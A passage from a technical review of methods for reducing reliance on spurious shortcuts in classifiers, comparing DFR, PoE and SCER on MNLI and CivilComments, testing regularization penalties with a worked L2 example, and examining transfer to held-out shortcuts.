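CBLoss was designed for classes of unequal size, LISA trains on mixtures of pairs of examples, and Focal gives more weight to examples that the model classifies poorly. Five methods share the wins on six benchmarks, so the ranking depends on the benchmark. However, which method wins is weak evidence about the kind of problem, because the runner-up may be very close and a real dataset can have several problems at once. For example, the main difficulty in Waterbirds is the planted background, but its classes are also unequal in size.

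$K$ can also be low when a shortcut is present. MultiNLI (MNLI) has a $K$ below zero, yet *UNMASK*'s edits showed that BERT relies on negation and word overlap on this dataset. $K$ covers only the attribute that defines the groups, and it measures whether one remedy, reweighting, helps, so it will be low if reweighting fails to remove a shortcut.

To find out which failures a method fixes, a tester could build the four training sets in the first table from the same cut-out birds and run every method on each set. A method that helps only with the second set corrects for class imbalance.

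### Direct measurements of reliance

Most comparisons infer reliance from accuracy. *UNMASK* also measured it directly, with the same kind of edits that had confirmed BERT's shortcuts. The table gives the share of the edits' average effect that each method eliminated, with the standard deviation over three runs, and worst-group accuracy on two tasks (all in percent):

| Method | Reduction in reliance | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
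|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| DFR | 62.3 ± 6.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 |
| DFR, whole network fine-tuned | 61.9 ± 5.9 | 68.6 | 67.0 |
| PoE | 51.7 ± 22.8 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| SCER | not measured | 73.9 | 67.1 |

A third version of DFR, which adds a random sample of the training data, reduced reliance by 60.2%. PoE's lower average isn't good evidence that it reduces reliance less, because the difference of about 10 points is smaller than its standard error of roughly 14 points.

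DFR and its fine-tuned version reduced reliance equally, but their worst-group accuracies on MNLI differ by 31 points. *UNMASK* doesn't name the task behind the reliance figures, so they may not come from MNLI. Either way, a smaller change in probability doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A model that gave every label a probability of one third would show no reliance on anything, but it would be useless. The reduction in reliance should therefore always appear beside accuracy on the core task.

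These percentages are also averages over all the confirmed patterns, so two methods could both average 60% even if one removed most of the reliance on word overlap and the other removed most of the reliance on negation. A separate percentage for each pattern would show whether two methods fix the same failure, and the edits needed to calculate it already exist.

No method was best on both tasks. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments but lost 24 points on MNLI, while PoE with group weights was best on HANS and among the weakest on CivilComments. *UNMASK*'s explanation is that identity words, such as names of religions, are associated with one class in CivilComments, and the network's features already separate toxic from non-toxic comments well. In MNLI, the patterns involve all three labels and the relation between two sentences, and a new last layer can't easily correct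 them.

Two methods can also differ in worst-group accuracy because one model predicts a particular label more readily than the other. On CivilComments, the researchers compared PoE trained on the patterns they discovered with PoE trained on ten insulting words strongly linked to the toxic label. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with the patterns and 69.3% with the words. For all eight identity groups, the discovered patterns gave higher accuracy on non-toxic comments and lower accuracy on toxic comments than the average of three simpler pattern lists.

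*UNMASK* attributes this to a weaker association between identity and toxicity, but a model that labels fewer comments toxic would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, one could adjust one model's threshold until both models flag the same share of comments that mention no identity, then compare them on comments that do mention one.

### When regularization removes a shortcut

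Regularization penalizes large weights in the hope that the model will give up features it doesn't need. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested four penalties on synthetic data in which the label depends on two known core features and two unknown ones. They added a shortcut that was correlated with other features or the label in the training data but random in the test data. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights on the unknown features and the shortcut, and L2 sums the squares of those weights. EYE combines the two and also takes the known features into account. The causal-effect penalty is a version of L2 that divides each squared weight by an estimate of how strongly the feature affects the label.

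| What the shortcut goes with in training | L1, L2 and EYE | Causal-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| known core features only | work | works |
| unknown core features and some known ones | fail | works |
| the label itself, with noise | fail | works |

All four penalties would have looked equally good in a test with only the first kind of shortcut. With that kind, L1 and L2 leave the known features unpenalized, so the model can get the shortcut's information from them instead. With the second kind, the penalties treat the unknown core features and the shortcut alike.

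The causal-effect penalty had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The researchers supplied effect values of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so it penalized the shortcut a thousand times as heavily. Its success shows that the penalty works if someone already knows which feature is the shortcut.

A simple penalty can even create reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the label equals an unknown core feature $U$, and the shortcut $S$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $U$, with both scaled to a variance of 1. Without a penalty, linear regression finds the exact answer, with a weight of 1 on $U$ and 0 on $S$. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes the equations for the weights to

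$$1.1\,b_U+0.9\,b_S=1,\qquad 0.9\,b_U+1.1\,b_S=0.9,$$

which gives $b_U=0.725$ and $b_S=0.225$. L2 prefers two moderate weights to one large one, so it moves part of the weight to the shortcut. Hong and colleagues state as a proposition that L2 never increases the shortcut's weight. This example contradicts that, and so does their own second experiment, where L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

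The results on real data were mixed. Suitable penalties worked on a version of Colored MNIST, but the known core features came from a separate model trained to predict the right label, which makes the task much like the first row of the table. On MNLI with planted negation words, penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on the shortcut also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known core features. A comparison should therefore also report how the core feature's weight or effect changes, since a penalty can appear to fix the shortcut when it has reduced the influence of every feature.

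### Transfer to shortcuts outside the training set

The last step tests whether a method makes a model more robust in general or only against the shortcuts used in training. The results of two experiments seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the patterns in SpuriVerse, and accuracy rose by about 40 points on patterns left out of training. Alavi covered four of eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were flipped.

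| | SpuriVerse | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | pretrained vision-language models | small image network trained from scratch |
| Training images | an obvious feature suggests the wrong answer | four shortcuts are random, four match the label 95% of the time |
| Does training reward the held-out shortcuts? | not by design | yes |
| Test images | a new misleading feature is present | the held-out shortcuts disagree with the label, the covered ones agree |

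The third row is probably the most important. In Alavi's experiment, the four uncovered shortcuts still predicted the label very well during training, so training rewarded the network for using them. Training on Yang and colleagues' images did not reward using the held-out patterns, and it repeatedly penalized the most obvious answer.

The models also started with different abilities. The vision-language models answered 73–81% of ordinary questions correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could teach them to use abilities they already had. The cat and dog network had to learn to recognize the animals from small pictures while easier features were available, and it reached only about 70% even with all eight shortcuts covered.

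Finally, part of the fall occurs because the model no longer benefits from the covered shortcuts, which agreed with the label on those test groups. The 42.4 points therefore don't measure increased reliance on the other four, and the results don't contradict each other.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of misleading images in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, accuracy improved on held-out patterns and fell on ordinary questions. They credit the diversity of the patterns for the improvement, but the number of patterns and the share of misleading images increased together. Varying the number of patterns while keeping the share fixed would separate their effects.

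*UNMASK* reports mixed results for SCER. SCER was given information only about the negation shortcut, yet it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, which tests word overlap, from 52.4% to 59.6%. With RoBERTa the gain was only 0.8 points. The two shortcuts are connected in MNLI, since about half of the pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise. A BERT model that can't use negation may have to learn another way to handle those pairs. If so, the gain depends on how the two shortcuts occur together in MNLI and wouldn't carry over to an unrelated shortcut.

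To test transfer properly, one would fine-tune the same pretrained model twice with the same repair, once on data where the held-out shortcut is unrelated to the label and once on data where it still predicts the label. A method that succeeds only in the first case needs training data in which the remaining shortcuts no longer predict the label, and such data is hard to provide without knowing what those shortcuts are.
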